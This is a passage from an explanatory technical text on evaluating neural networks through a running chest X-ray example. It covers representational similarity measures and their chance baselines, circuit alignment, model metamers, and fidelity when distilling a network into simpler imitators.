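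When networks trained on ImageNet were applied to new images of food, plants and animals, selecting copies this way gave better results than selecting them by accuracy on home validation images. The method assumes that accuracy on the new source rises to a single peak during training and then falls. Guiroy and colleagues expect it to be least sensitive when the shift is mild, but in that case the best copy for home images should also be nearly the best for the new ones. The second hospital could try using the method to select from saved copies of the X-ray network, but the method would not estimate the selected copy's accuracy.

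## Comparing representations between networks, domains and people

The geometric measures describe one network's representation at a time. An evaluator may also want to know whether two networks represent the same X-rays alike, whether one network handles images from two sources in the same way, or whether it treats images as equivalent when people would. Wu, Saha and colleagues (2025) count more than 100 proposed scores for such comparisons in *Measuring the Measures*.

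### The same information in different coordinates

If the developer trains the X-ray network twice from different random seeds, haze at the base of a lung might raise activation 17 in one copy and activation 402, or a mixture of fifty activations, in the other. Comparing the two layers activation by activation would then suggest that the copies have nothing in common, even if both layers contain the same information.

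Similarity measures therefore compare a whole set of images at once. The evaluator runs the same n images through both networks and records the activations in two tables, X and Y, with a row for each image and a column for each activation. The tables can have different numbers of columns. The evaluator then centres each column by subtracting its mean.

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) looks for a weighted sum of X's columns and a weighted sum of Y's columns that correlate as strongly as possible across the images:

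$$\rho_1 = \max_{a,b}\ \mathrm{corr}(Xa,\,Yb)$$

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) then finds further pairs of sums, uncorrelated with the earlier ones, up to the number of columns in the narrower table. The score is often the average of these correlations. A variant called SVCCA first drops the directions in which the activations hardly vary.

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) comes from neuroscience. The evaluator measures the distance between each network's representations of every pair of images and computes the rank correlation between the two lists of distances. The score is high if the same pairs of images are close together in both networks.

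Kornblith and colleagues proposed centred kernel alignment (CKA) in 2019, and it is now probably the most popular measure in machine learning. Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich (2025), in *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality*, write its linear form as

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries. The numerator is large if columns of X vary together with columns of Y, and the denominator keeps the score between 0 and 1.

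The table shows what happens to each score when one network's activations change and the other's stay the same. RSA uses straight-line distances here.

| Change to one network's activations | CCA | RSA | Linear CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reordering the neurons | Same | Same | Same |
| Rotating the whole space | Same | Same | Same |
| Multiplying everything by one number | Same | Same | Same |
| Stretching some directions more than others | Same | Can change | Can change |

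### CKA on three images

An example with three images shows how much the last row matters. X has one column, (1, 0, −1), and Y has the same column and a second, (1, −2, 1). All the columns already have a mean of zero.

The dot product of X with the column it shares with Y is 2, and with Y's other column it is 0, so the numerator is 2² + 0² = 4. XᵀX is 2. YᵀY has 2 and 6 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so its Frobenius norm is √(4 + 36), or about 6.32. CKA is therefore 4/(2 × 6.32), or about 0.32, even though Y's first column is exactly X.

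CCA gives 1, because it can put all its weight on the column that X and Y share. RSA gives −1, because the first and third images are the furthest apart in X (a distance of 2, compared with 1 for the other pairs) but the closest together in Y (2, compared with 3.2).

Dividing Y's second column by 10 removes no information, but two of the three scores change completely:

| | CCA | Linear CKA | RSA |
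|---|---|---|---|
| Y as given | 1 | 0.32 | −1 |
| Y with its second column divided by 10 | 1 | 1.00 | 1 |

CKA and RSA give more weight to directions with more variance. If scanner type accounts for most of the variation in an X-ray network's activations and diagnosis for little, two such networks could have a high CKA because they represent scanner type similarly, even if they represent diagnosis differently.

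Similarity also depends on which transformations are allowed. No multiple of X's single column, x, gives Y's second column, but the formula 3x² − 2 does. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) makes the general point that two representations can look different to an observer limited to simple transformations but identical to a more capable one.

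### Similarity by chance

In the example, CCA would be 1 whatever X contained, because Y's two columns can be combined to give any three numbers that add up to zero. The perfect score is therefore not evidence that X and Y are similar. The CKA of 0.32 is no better as evidence, because shuffling the images in X, so that its rows no longer matched those in Y, would give a CKA of 0.79 in four of the six possible orders.

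Real networks have the same problem. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that the CKA of two unrelated representations grows with their width relative to the number of images. If all d activations are independent and vary equally, the CKA expected by chance is roughly d/(n + d) for n images. For two unrelated X-ray networks with 1,024 activations each, it would be about 0.5 with 1,000 images and 0.09 with 10,000. Real activations are correlated, so the effective d should be closer to the participation ratio, which can be far smaller than the number of activations.

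Depth also inflates the scores. Researchers often don't know which layers of two networks correspond, so they compare every layer of one with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two 50-layer networks have 2,500 such pairs, and the highest of 2,500 chance scores will usually be well above their average.

Gröger and colleagues correct both problems by shuffling. They randomly reorder the rows of one table many times, recompute the score each time, and find the value that only, say, 5% of the shuffled scores exceed. They set any observed score below this threshold to 0 and rescale scores above it so that the maximum remains 1. If the threshold is 0.52, an observed CKA of 0.60 becomes (0.60 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52), or 0.17. When they report the highest score over all pairs of layers, they repeat the search over pairs for every shuffle.

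The correction changed the evidence for the Platonic representation hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. The hypothesis holds that networks become more alike as they grow, even when some learn from images and others from text. After correction, most of this trend disappeared for measures such as CKA that use the whole space. Measures based only on whether an image has the same nearest neighbours in both networks still showed significant agreement, but the distances to those neighbours did not agree. The chance level for these neighbour measures is much lower, at k/(n − 1) for k neighbours among n images, or about 1% for ten neighbours among 1,000 images.

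### Whether the scores track behaviour

A similarity score is useful for evaluation if networks with similar representations also behave similarly. *ReSi* (2024), the first comprehensive benchmark for measures of representational similarity, applies six tests to 24 measures on image, text and graph networks. Two of the tests check whether pairs of networks with lower similarity also differ more in accuracy or in their outputs. Different measures can lead to different conclusions about the same networks, so the benchmark is meant to help researchers choose a measure for a particular kind of network and purpose.

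Most measures compare one layer with another. *From Layers to Networks* (Khandait and Gerken, 2026) combines several layers first. It treats each layer as a random walk that tends to move from an image to similar ones, and takes steps in the different layers in turn. Two images are then strongly linked only if intermediate images connect them through all the layers, which reduces the influence of any one layer's quirks. Versions of CKA and a related measure built this way gave the best results so far on *ReSi*'s accuracy and output tests in several image and text settings. They also did best on a separate test that compares similarity with accuracy on out-of-distribution data.

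Wu's team instead asked whether the measures can distinguish between families of networks. They compared 35 vision models from six families, such as convolutional networks and transformers trained with or without labels. In the table, d′ is the difference between the average similarity within families and the average similarity across families, divided by the typical spread. The AUROC measures how well similarity separates same-family pairs from different-family pairs.

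| Measure | How it matches two networks | d′ | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA | Compares distances without matching neurons | 3.95 | 0.926 |
| Soft matching | Pairs up individual neurons | 3.59 | 0.899 |
| Procrustes | Rotates one space onto the other | 3.03 | 0.898 |
| Linear predictivity | Uses any linear map | 2.02 | 0.814 |

The more freely a measure can transform one network's representations to match another's, the worse it separates the families. This doesn't make RSA the best measure for an evaluator. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the test assumes networks in the same family should be more alike, and that networks from different families sometimes converge. For example, two X-ray networks of different designs could give the same diagnoses.

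Model stitching is a more direct approach. The evaluator connects the early layers of network A to the late layers of network B with a small trained connector, then divides the accuracy of the combination by B's own accuracy. If B is 90% accurate and the combination is 81% accurate, the ratio is 0.9. Almudévar and Ortega show that the evaluator has to do this in both directions, because success in one direction shows only that A contains what B needs. They use the lower of the two ratios as the score.

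They also prove that two representations with the same information about the input have the same information about every task that depends only on the input. But two representations can have the same information about one task and different information about the input. For example, one X-ray network might encode the size of the heart and another discard it, while both keep everything needed to diagnose pneumonia. A low similarity score is therefore weak evidence that two networks will give different diagnoses. The theorem applies only to exact equality and the best possible readout, so a CKA of 0.95 doesn't guarantee that two networks' existing classifiers agree.

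### The circuit alignment score

Measures based on activations describe the result of a network's computation in a layer, and two networks could reach the same result by different routes. Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?*, compare the routes instead. Their circuit alignment score (CAS), published in September 2026, measures whether a network uses the same circuit for a class when the images come from different domains, such as photographs and paintings. The procedure is as follows:

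1. Freeze a network pretrained on ImageNet and insert small trainable modules, called adapters, after three of its later layers. Train the adapters and a new final classifier on labelled images from several source domains.
2. For one class in one domain, set each adapter neuron to zero in turn and record how much the score for that class changes. Keep the 30 neurons per layer with the largest effect. In transformers, do the same for attention heads.
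3. Set each of these neurons to zero again and record how much the selected neurons in the next layer change. Draw a connection wherever the change exceeds a small threshold. The resulting network of neurons and connections is the circuit for that class in that domain.
4. Compare the circuits from two domains by counting the small branching patterns they share, on a scale where identical circuits score 1.
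5. Subtract the average similarity between circuits for different classes from the average similarity between circuits for the same class.
6. Average the result over all pairs of source domains.

Put the similarities in a table S, with a row for each class's circuit in one domain and a column for each class's circuit in the other, in the same order. With c classes, step 5 is

$$\mathrm{CAS}=\frac{\mathrm{tr}(S)}{c}-\frac{\mathrm{sum}(S)-\mathrm{tr}(S)}{c(c-1)}$$

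where tr(S) adds up the diagonal, which holds the same-class similarities, and sum(S) adds up the whole table.

Suppose an X-ray network is trained on images from two hospitals. Between the hospitals, its pneumonia circuits have a similarity of 0.8 and its healthy circuits 0.7, while the two pairs that mix pneumonia with healthy have similarities of 0.3 and 0.2. The score is the average for matching diagnoses minus the average for mixed ones, 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. It would fall if the network used different circuits to diagnose pneumonia at each hospital, or if it used much the same circuit for both diagnoses.

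Banerjee's team tested the score on 48 networks, which combined four designs, four training methods and three ways of preventing overfitting. The main dataset, PACS, has photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches in seven classes. The team trained each network on three of these domains and used the score to predict its accuracy on the fourth. The table gives rank correlations with that accuracy. ATC and ALine-D are label-free estimators, and CSS is another circuit-based score, tested only on transformers.

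| Predictor | Data from the new domain | PACS | Office-Home | DomainNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAS | None | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy on home validation images | None | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| CKA | None | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| SVCCA | None | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| RSA | None | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| ALine-D | Unlabelled images | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| ATC | Unlabelled images | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
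| CSS | Unlabelled images | 0.98 | 0.81 | 0.70 |

The main comparison is between CAS and CKA, but home validation accuracy is a stronger baseline than CKA and much easier to compute, with a correlation of 0.73 on PACS. Using CAS instead of validation accuracy can make little practical difference. When cartoons were the new domain, the best network was among the top five by CAS and the top seven by validation accuracy, so testing the top seven by either measure on labelled cartoons would have found it.

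The figure for CKA is also hard to interpret. CKA needs the same inputs in both tables, but a photograph has no matching sketch. The main text describes CKA as computed on numerical summaries of the circuits, while the appendix describes it as computed on the activations of the second-to-last layer, where CKA is usually applied.

CAS needs labelled images from several source domains and adapters trained on them, although the paper presents it as a prediction from a network's weights alone. With only one source domain, there are no pairs of domains to compare, and the correlation with accuracy was about 0.39 to 0.52. The first hospital could treat its portable and fixed scanners as two domains. A high score would then show that the circuits survive a change of scanner, but this may be weak evidence that they would survive a change of hospital.

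The mathematical guarantee covers less than the link to accuracy. Let m be the true difference between two networks' scores, averaged over all possible domains, and σ the amount by which this difference varies from domain to domain. With M randomly chosen domains, the probability of ranking the two networks in the wrong order is at most

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{M\,m^2}$$

If σ equals m and there are three domains, the bound is one in three. More domains tighten it, but it applies only to the order of the networks' true scores. Banerjee and colleagues assume that this order matches the networks' order by accuracy. They support the assumption with a proof for networks that make no errors in any domain, and check it on the same 48 networks that provide the main result.

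They also chose the settings that gave the highest correlation on those networks. On PACS, the correlation peaked at 0.88 with 30 neurons per layer, and was 0.71 with five and 0.83 with 164. The best number on Office-Home was 60, which gave 0.82, while 30 would have given 0.78. On DomainNet it was 164, which gave 0.79, while 40, the closest they tried to 30, gave 0.70. Tuning therefore explains only part of the method's lead over validation accuracy.

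Among networks of different designs trained by the same method, the correlation between CAS and accuracy was still at least 0.89. This comparison matters because CAS could otherwise be detecting only the training method. Networks trained in the ordinary way had low scores and low accuracy, while those trained by a method designed to find features that work in every domain had high scores and high accuracy.

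Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) point out in *Certified Circuits* that replacing a few example images with equivalent ones can change which circuit a method finds. Banerjee's team measured this by extracting circuits from different random subsets of the same domain. On PACS, these circuits differed by 0.10 on average, compared with 0.50 between domains, so the choice of images does not explain most of the difference between domains.

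Anani and colleagues make circuit extraction more stable by running it on many random subsets of the images and keeping only the parts that appear consistently. If each run omits 90% of the images at random and a part must appear in more than 90% of runs, that part is guaranteed, with a chosen level of confidence, to stay in the circuit after any four additions, deletions or replacements among the images. The resulting circuits were smaller and worked better on shifted images.

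CAS is a promising way to choose among networks trained on several domains, but it still needs to be tested on networks that weren't used to set it up. It only ranks the candidate networks, so it doesn't replace the radiologist's 200 labels.

### Images that only the network finds equivalent

Two images that look nothing alike can have the same representation in a network. If a layer recorded only average brightness, every later layer would respond identically to an X-ray and a plain grey square of the same brightness. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) use the term "model metamer" for an input whose representation matches that of a natural input in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. The term comes from research on human vision, where metamers are physically different stimuli, such as two mixtures of light, that look the same.

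To make a metamer, the team recorded a network's activations for a natural image at one layer. They then took an image of random noise and adjusted its pixels step by step until its activations at that layer matched. They accepted the result only if the match was far closer than between random pairs of natural images and the network put both images in the same class. Because every later layer receives the same input, the rest of the network responds to both images in the same way.

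People then sorted the metamers into 16 categories. For ten image networks, they recognised most metamers made from early layers, but their accuracy fell to near chance for the last layers, where many metamers looked like noise. Results were similar for two networks that recognise spoken words, whose metamers from late layers sounded like noise. Training image networks without labels, or on pictures altered to reduce the networks' reliance on texture, did not help.

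A metamer is the reverse of an adversarial example, because it can look completely different to people without changing the network's answer. A network could be robust to every small adversarial perturbation and still classify noise as pneumonia.

Adversarial training made metamers easier for people to recognise, while training with random changes to the inputs of the same size did not. But among 25 adversarially trained image networks, robustness did not correlate significantly with how recognisable the metamers were (r = 0.31, p = 0.099). Two modified versions of AlexNet, an early image network, were about equally robust, yet people found one version's metamers much easier to recognise.

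How well people recognise a network's metamers doesn't predict its performance on shifted data either. Across 26 image networks, the correlation between metamer recognition and robustness to out-of-distribution images was −0.16 on ImageNet-C and −0.17 on another benchmark, neither significantly different from zero. The second hospital therefore shouldn't choose between X-ray networks by showing their metamers to radiologists. A scanner will hardly ever produce noise images of this kind, and a network can pass the test without being any good, since, as Feather and colleagues note, a model that simply copied its input would pass.

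The test is more useful for identifying what information a layer has discarded. Other networks also failed to recognise most metamers generated from late layers, and the metamers that were hard for other networks were usually hard for people too. This suggests that much of what a network treats as equivalent is specific to that network rather than required by the task.

### Whether robust networks become alike

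Adversarial training seems to remove some of these peculiarities, since other networks recognised the metamers of adversarially trained networks more often. Jones and colleagues had gone further in 2022. They found that robust ImageNet networks of different designs had very similar representations, and proposed that studying one would be enough to understand the rest. If so, an evaluator could reuse much of the work done on one robust network when assessing another.

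Klabunde and colleagues tested this claim on more datasets and with four similarity measures, including CKA and nearest-neighbour overlap. They compared networks trained against attacks of the same strength. On ImageNet, similarity rose with robustness by all four measures, as Jones's team had found with CKA. On CIFAR-10 and a 100-class subset of ImageNet, only nearest-neighbour overlap was significantly related to robustness.

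They also built images much like metamers, but started from a photograph of a different class instead of noise. For ordinary networks, the finished image looked almost the same as the starting photograph, while for robust ones it showed parts of the target, such as a fish's fins. If another network gives the finished image a similar representation, the two networks probably rely on the same features. This similarity rose with robustness on all three datasets.

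On ordinary images, pairs of more robust networks agreed on the answer less often, which may be partly because robust networks were less accurate. The similarity of their representations didn't predict which images they would disagree on. Among the most robust ImageNet networks, three of the four similarity measures were higher on images where two networks disagreed than on images where they agreed. The fourth, the overlap between neighbours, was lower where they disagreed, but by less than one neighbour in ten.

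The disagreements seem to arise in the final classifier. When the team replaced each robust network's classifier with a newly trained one, most pairs of networks agreed more often, even though the new classifiers were less accurate. The original networks had therefore given different answers from similar representations. An evaluator who finds a high CKA between a new X-ray network and one that has already passed its tests still has to compare their diagnoses.

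## Building a simpler model that imitates the network

An evaluator can also train a simple imitator, such as a short decision tree, on the X-ray network's outputs to find out how complicated the network's behaviour is. Researchers call this distillation, and they call the target network the teacher and the imitator the student. They mostly use distillation to make models that need less computation to run.

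### Choosing the imitator, the questions and the measure of mismatch

In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found places in its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. They had run many statistical tests without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) warns that many methods for explaining neural networks go wrong in a similar way, because they return plausible explanations even for networks with random weights. It proposes treating every explanation as a simpler model of the network and stating the choices behind it:

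- the admissible imitators, such as all decision trees with at most eight leaves;
- the questions, and how often each one comes up, such as the diagnoses of the first hospital's X-rays;
- the measure of mismatch, such as 0 when the two answers are the same and 1 when they differ.

An imitator e then has an average mismatch of

$$L(e) = \sum_q w_q\,D(t_q,\,e_q)$$

where $w_q$ is the share of the time that question q comes up, $t_q$ the network's answer to it, $e_q$ the imitator's answer and D the measure of mismatch. With the 0-or-1 measure, fidelity is 1 − L. The lowest L that any admissible imitator can reach is called the residual risk. If it is high, the whole class is too simple for the behaviour in question.

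The class of imitator determines what the evaluator can learn from a match:

| Imitator | What it can use | What a match would show to be unnecessary |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model | A weighted sum of the inputs | Interactions between inputs |
| Short decision tree | A few yes-or-no tests in sequence | Everything except those tests |
| Network with one hidden layer | One round of computed features | Depth |
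| Patch classifier | Small pieces of an image | The arrangement of the pieces |
| Word-sequence (n-gram) rules | The last few words | Earlier text |

For the X-ray network, the procedure could be as follows:

1. Choose inputs that a person can read. A tree that tested single pixels would be meaningless to a radiologist, so the evaluator computes 12 measurements for each image, such as the haziness of each lung, the exposure and the type of scanner.
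2. Run the network on many images and record its outputs. The images need no diagnoses, so the first hospital can use 5,000 old, unlabelled X-rays. Ba and Caruana (2014) advise in *Do Deep Nets Really Need to be Deep?* against reusing the network's own training images, because the network may have overfitted to them.
3. Fit the tree to these outputs.
4. Measure its fidelity on other images, here the 1,000 labelled ones, and measure its accuracy separately.

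### Training on scores instead of answers

A network's answers don't show how close each decision was, so researchers usually train the imitator on the scores behind them. A classifier computes a raw score for each class, called a logit, and converts the logits z into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/\tau}}$$

The temperature τ is 1 in normal use. Ba and Caruana trained their imitators to match the logits directly, by minimising

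$$\frac{1}{2T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert g(x^{(t)})-z^{(t)}\rVert_2^2$$

over T inputs, where g(x) is the imitator's list of logits. They give the example of a network that assigns three classes probabilities of 0.000000002, 0.00004 and 0.9999. An imitator trained on these probabilities can almost ignore the first two classes. The logits, 10, 20 and 30, make it clear that the network scores the second class well above the first. But logits of −10, 0 and 10 would give exactly the same probabilities, so an imitator trained on logits also has to learn differences that never affect the output.

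Hinton and colleagues proposed a compromise in 2015, which is to raise the temperature of both models and minimise

$$-\tau^2\sum_j p_j^{\text{teacher}}\log p_j^{\text{student}}$$

Suppose the logit for pneumonia exceeds the logit for healthy lungs by 4 on one X-ray and by 8 on another. At a temperature of 1, the probabilities of pneumonia are 98.2% and 99.97%, which are hard to tell apart. At a temperature of 4, they are 73% and 88%. As the temperature rises further, training the simpler model on these probabilities becomes nearly the same as training it to match the logits. A tree can also use the network's probabilities if each leaf stores their average for the images that reach it.

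### Why accuracy cannot stand in for fidelity

On the 1,000 labelled images, the network makes 100 errors and the tree makes 120. If they have no errors in common, they disagree on 220 images and the tree's fidelity is 78%. If the tree repeats all 100 of the network's errors, they disagree on 20 images and its fidelity is 98%. With these error rates, fidelity could be anywhere between those two figures, and it would be about 80% if the errors were unrelated.

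The evaluator therefore compares the answers image by image:

| | Tree right | Tree wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network right | 860 | 40 | 900 |
| Network wrong | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Total | 880 | 120 | 1,000 |

The tree has 94% fidelity and repeats 80 of the network's 100 errors, so its rules may help explain those 80. *Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification* (2026) analyses student models that come closer to a flawed teacher but not to the truth. A developer would consider this a failure of distillation, but an evaluator wants the imitator to copy the network's flaws.

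Papers on distillation often report only accuracy. Mosafi, David and Netanyahu (2019), in *DeepMimic*, trained a student that was 73.58% accurate on CIFAR-10, against 73.14% for its teacher, and concluded that the knowledge had transferred successfully. Two models with those accuracies could agree on anywhere from 47% to 99.6% of the images. The paper also shows that both models confuse the same pairs of classes, such as cats and dogs, about equally often. This is better evidence, but the two models could still be making those mistakes on different images.

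An imitator can also reach high fidelity for trivial reasons. If the network called 94% of images healthy, an imitator that always answered "healthy" would match the tree's score. As with error consistency, some agreement also arises because both models are accurate. Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) introduced a control for this in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* by training a second student in the same way on a different teacher and measuring its agreement with the first teacher. Students of the other teacher often agreed with the first teacher nearly as well as its own student did.

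In the X-ray example, the evaluator fits a second tree to another training run of the network, and this tree agrees with the original network on 91% of images. The first tree agrees on 94%, so only three percentage points of its agreement are specific to the network it imitates. The first tree is still useful, but most of what it captures is probably common to networks trained on this hospital's data.

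### Imitating the network around one image

A model that is too simple to imitate the network on every image may still imitate it on slight variations of a single image. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced a method for this called LIME in *Why Should I Trust You?*. To explain one diagnosis of pneumonia, the evaluator takes these steps:

1. Divide the X-ray into patches of similar neighbouring pixels.
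2. Make many copies, each with a random selection of patches greyed out. For each copy z, a list z′ of ones and zeros records which patches are still visible.
3. Run the network on every copy and record f(z), the probability of pneumonia.
4. Weight each copy by its closeness to the original image x, using $\pi_x(z)=\exp(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2)$, where D is the distance between the two and σ sets how quickly the weight falls off.
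5. Select a small number of patches, such as ten, with a form of regression that sets most weights to zero. Then fit a linear model g to those patches by minimising

$$\sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z')\bigr)^2$$

The fitted weight of a patch estimates how much it raises the probability. Take an image with only two patches that matter, a hazy area of lung and the metal token, and suppose that two networks give these probabilities of pneumonia:

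| Visible patches | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Haze and token | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Haze only | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Token only | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Neither | 0.2 | 0.2 |

A linear model fits network A exactly, with a constant of 0.2 and weights of 0.4 for the haze and 0.3 for the token, so the token contributes three-quarters as much as the haze. Network B gives the same high probability whether one patch is visible or both. If all four copies count equally, the best linear model for network B has a constant of 0.375 and gives each patch a weight of 0.35. It is wrong by 0.175 on every copy and predicts an impossible probability of 1.075 for the original image. It also predicts that hiding only the token would lower the probability by 0.35, when doing so changes nothing. The evaluator should therefore always check how well the linear model fits, and Ribeiro and colleagues suggest reporting this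 with the explanation.

Fitting the linear model to logits, or squeezing its output into the range from 0 to 1, stops it from predicting impossible probabilities. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) notes that either change makes the weights harder to interpret, because they no longer measure how much the probability itself changes. Neither change would make network B's rule linear.

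LIME can expose a shortcut that is not visible in a test score. Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to a text classifier that separated messages about atheism from messages about Christianity with 94% test accuracy. The explanation for one message gave large weights to words unrelated to religion, such as "Posting". That word occurs in 22% of the training messages, 99% of which are in the atheism class.

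But LIME can't find a cause that remains when patches are greyed out, such as the overall exposure of an X-ray. The grey patches may also change the answer themselves, like the black patches in the earlier tests. And because the copies are random, a second run can give different weights. Ribeiro and colleagues considered the method fairly robust to this, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) treats the sampling as a source of uncertainty that users shouldn't overlook. Running LIME several times on the same image shows how stable the weights are. Even stable weights may be wrong for the next patient, since a good fit around one image doesn't imply a good fit elsewhere.

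### From extracted trees to shallow networks

In 1996, Craven and Shavlik published TREPAN, an early method for imitating a whole network. It grows a decision tree from the network's outputs. Few training examples reach the deeper branches of a tree, so TREPAN generates new inputs for those branches and runs the network on them. On four tasks, including the diagnosis of heart disease, the trees' outputs matched those of their networks on about 86% to 96% of test examples. The trees were also more accurate than trees trained directly on the data.

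Ba and Caruana used imitation to test whether deep networks need their depth. They trained networks with a single hidden layer to match an ensemble of nine deeper networks on TIMIT, a collection of speech recordings, and measured the error rate in recognising speech sounds.

| Network | Trained on | Error |
|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer, 8,000 units | Labels | 23.1% |
| Three hidden layers | Labels | 21.9% |
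| Convolutional network | Labels | 19.5% |
| Ensemble of nine convolutional networks | Labels | 18.5% |
| One hidden layer, 8,000 units | Ensemble's logits | 21.6% |
| One hidden layer, 400,000 units | Ensemble's logits | 20.0% |

With 8,000 units, the shallow imitator was slightly more accurate than a network with three hidden layers and about the same number of weights. A shallow network of this size can therefore represent a function that accurate, even though training on the labels didn't produce one. Ba and Caruana suggested that depth may mainly make learning easier.

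Their evidence from images was weaker. On CIFAR-10, the shallow imitator needed a convolutional layer, which applies the same small filters across the whole image. Its error rate was 14.2%, against 11.0% for the ensemble it imitated. Ba and Caruana didn't report fidelity, which could be anywhere from 75% to 97% given these error rates.

In *Do Deep Convolutional Nets Really Need to be Deep and Convolutional?*, Urban, Geras and colleagues (2016) replied with a more demanding experiment. Their teacher, an ensemble of 16 networks, had 93.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10. They trained students of many designs on its logits and searched automatically for good training settings for each. The table gives the students' accuracy at the smallest and largest sizes.

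| Student | 1 million weights | 31.6 million weights |
|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer, no convolution | 65.8% | 70.2% |
| Two hidden layers, no convolution | 66.2% | 74.3% |
| Five hidden layers, no convolution | 66.4% | 71.5% |
| One convolutional layer | 84.5% | 87.7% |
| Two convolutional layers | 87.9% | 90.3% |
| Four convolutional layers | 91.3% | 92.6% |

The smallest student with two convolutional layers beat the largest student with one. Adding ordinary layers to the students without convolution hardly helped. Urban and colleagues reported only accuracy, but that is enough to rule out good imitation by a student with 74.3% accuracy, which can agree with a teacher with 93.8% accuracy on at most 80.5% of images. The best student could agree on anything from 86.4% to 98.8%, so its accuracy alone doesn't show how faithfully it imitates the teacher.

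### What a successful imitation shows

If an imitator matches the network on the tested inputs, the imitator's method is enough to produce those answers, but the network may produce them in another way. For example, a deep network could compute the same rule as a decision tree through thousands of activations, none of which corresponds to one of the tree's tests.

Linear models imitate networks best early in training. In 2019 Kalimeris and colleagues compared a network's answers F with the answers L of a linear classifier and with the labels Y. They measured how much of the network's performance the linear classifier accounts for by

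$$I(F;Y)-I(F;Y\mid L)$$

The first term is the information that the network's answers carry about the labels, and the second is how much of that information remains once the linear classifier's answers are known. In the first stage of training, the linear classifier accounted for almost all of the network's improvement. The network later learned more complicated functions while keeping the part of its performance that the linear classifier could explain. An evaluator who tests a copy saved early in training may therefore find it much simpler than the finished network.

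Small patches are enough to classify many photographs. In 2019, Brendel and Bethge built a classifier that scores each patch of about 33 by 33 pixels separately and averages the scores, so it can't use the arrangement of the patches. The right class was among its top five answers for 87.6% of ImageNet test images, and its errors resembled those of standard networks such as VGG-16. Because they trained it on labels rather than on another network's outputs, the result is better evidence of what ImageNet requires than of how any particular network works. If a patch classifier closely imitated the X-ray network, the network's diagnoses could be reproduced without comparing the left lung with the right.

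In 2024, Timothy Nguyen compared a small language model with n-gram rules, which predict the next token based on what most often followed the last few tokens in the training text. For each passage, Nguyen chose the rule whose prediction was closest to the model's. The chosen rule's top prediction matched the model's 79% of the time on simple children's stories and 68% of the time on Wikipedia. This shows how often some simple rule gives the model's answer, but an imitator would also need a way to choose the rule without seeing that answer.

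Several imitators may fit equally well. Suppose all portable X-rays at the first hospital carry a metal token and no others do. A tree that tests for the token and a tree that tests for the scanner type would then have the same fidelity, however many of the hospital's images the evaluator used. In the terms of *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, the task isn't identifiable, and the evaluator should report both trees. Testing the network on altered images can distinguish them. If the evaluator paints out the token and the network's diagnoses stay the same, the tree that tests for the token is wrong.

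The paper also recommends running the same analysis on networks with random weights. The evaluator could fit trees to 20 untrained copies of the X-ray network, adjusting each copy's threshold so that it classifies as many images as pneumonia as the trained network does. If the trees imitate these copies just as well, the 94% is no evidence that the network learned simple medical rules in training. If the trained network's tree has higher fidelity than all 20, the p-value is 1/21, or just under 0.05.

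### Why a failed imitation is ambiguous

An imitator may fail because the network's behaviour is too complex for it or because training didn't find the best imitator of its class. Urban and colleagues acknowledged this about their own students, so they searched thoroughly for good training settings. They still thought a shallow network with no convolution and up to 100 million weights was very unlikely to match a convolutional one. In 2023 Bachmann and colleagues reached 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with networks that had no convolution, after first training them on a much larger collection of photographs. Those networks were deeper than Urban's students and learned from labels rather than from another network, so the result doesn't refute the claim about shallow networks. But it shows that the low scores of students without convolution were partly due to how they were trained.

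Stanton's team gave the student the same design as the teacher, so a perfect imitator certainly existed, since a copy of the teacher's weights would have agreed with the teacher on every image. With a small network for handwritten digits and enough extra images, students reached over 99% agreement with their teacher. With a ResNet-56 on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, agreement on test images stayed below 80% even after the team added 50,000 synthetic images. When the teacher was an ensemble of five networks, agreement was 84.5% with the basic method and 86% with the best of many ways of altering the training images.

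The students didn't match the teacher even on the images they were trained on. In a simpler test with a smaller network, ResNet-20, agreement on the training images was 79% after 300 passes through the data and 83% after 5,000. The team then started students from a blend of random weights and the teacher's final weights. Students still failed when the blend had 25% of the teacher's weights, but reached nearly 100% agreement when it had 37.5%. The student could represent the teacher exactly, so the difficulty was in finding the right weights.

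An evaluator can use a few checks to narrow down why a simpler model fails to imitate a network. Suppose that a tree agrees with the X-ray network on only 80% of new images. If it also agrees on only 80% of the images used to fit it, more images will probably not help. The evaluator can then look for images that have the same 12 measurements but get different diagnoses from the network. No tree can tell these images apart, so any tree will disagree with the network on some of them, and the hospital needs better measurements. To test the fitting procedure, the evaluator can make up a tree of the same size, label the images with it, and see whether the procedure recovers those labels. If it doesn't, the evaluator can learn little about the network from the procedure's failure to imitate it.

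### Fidelity in newer work on distillation

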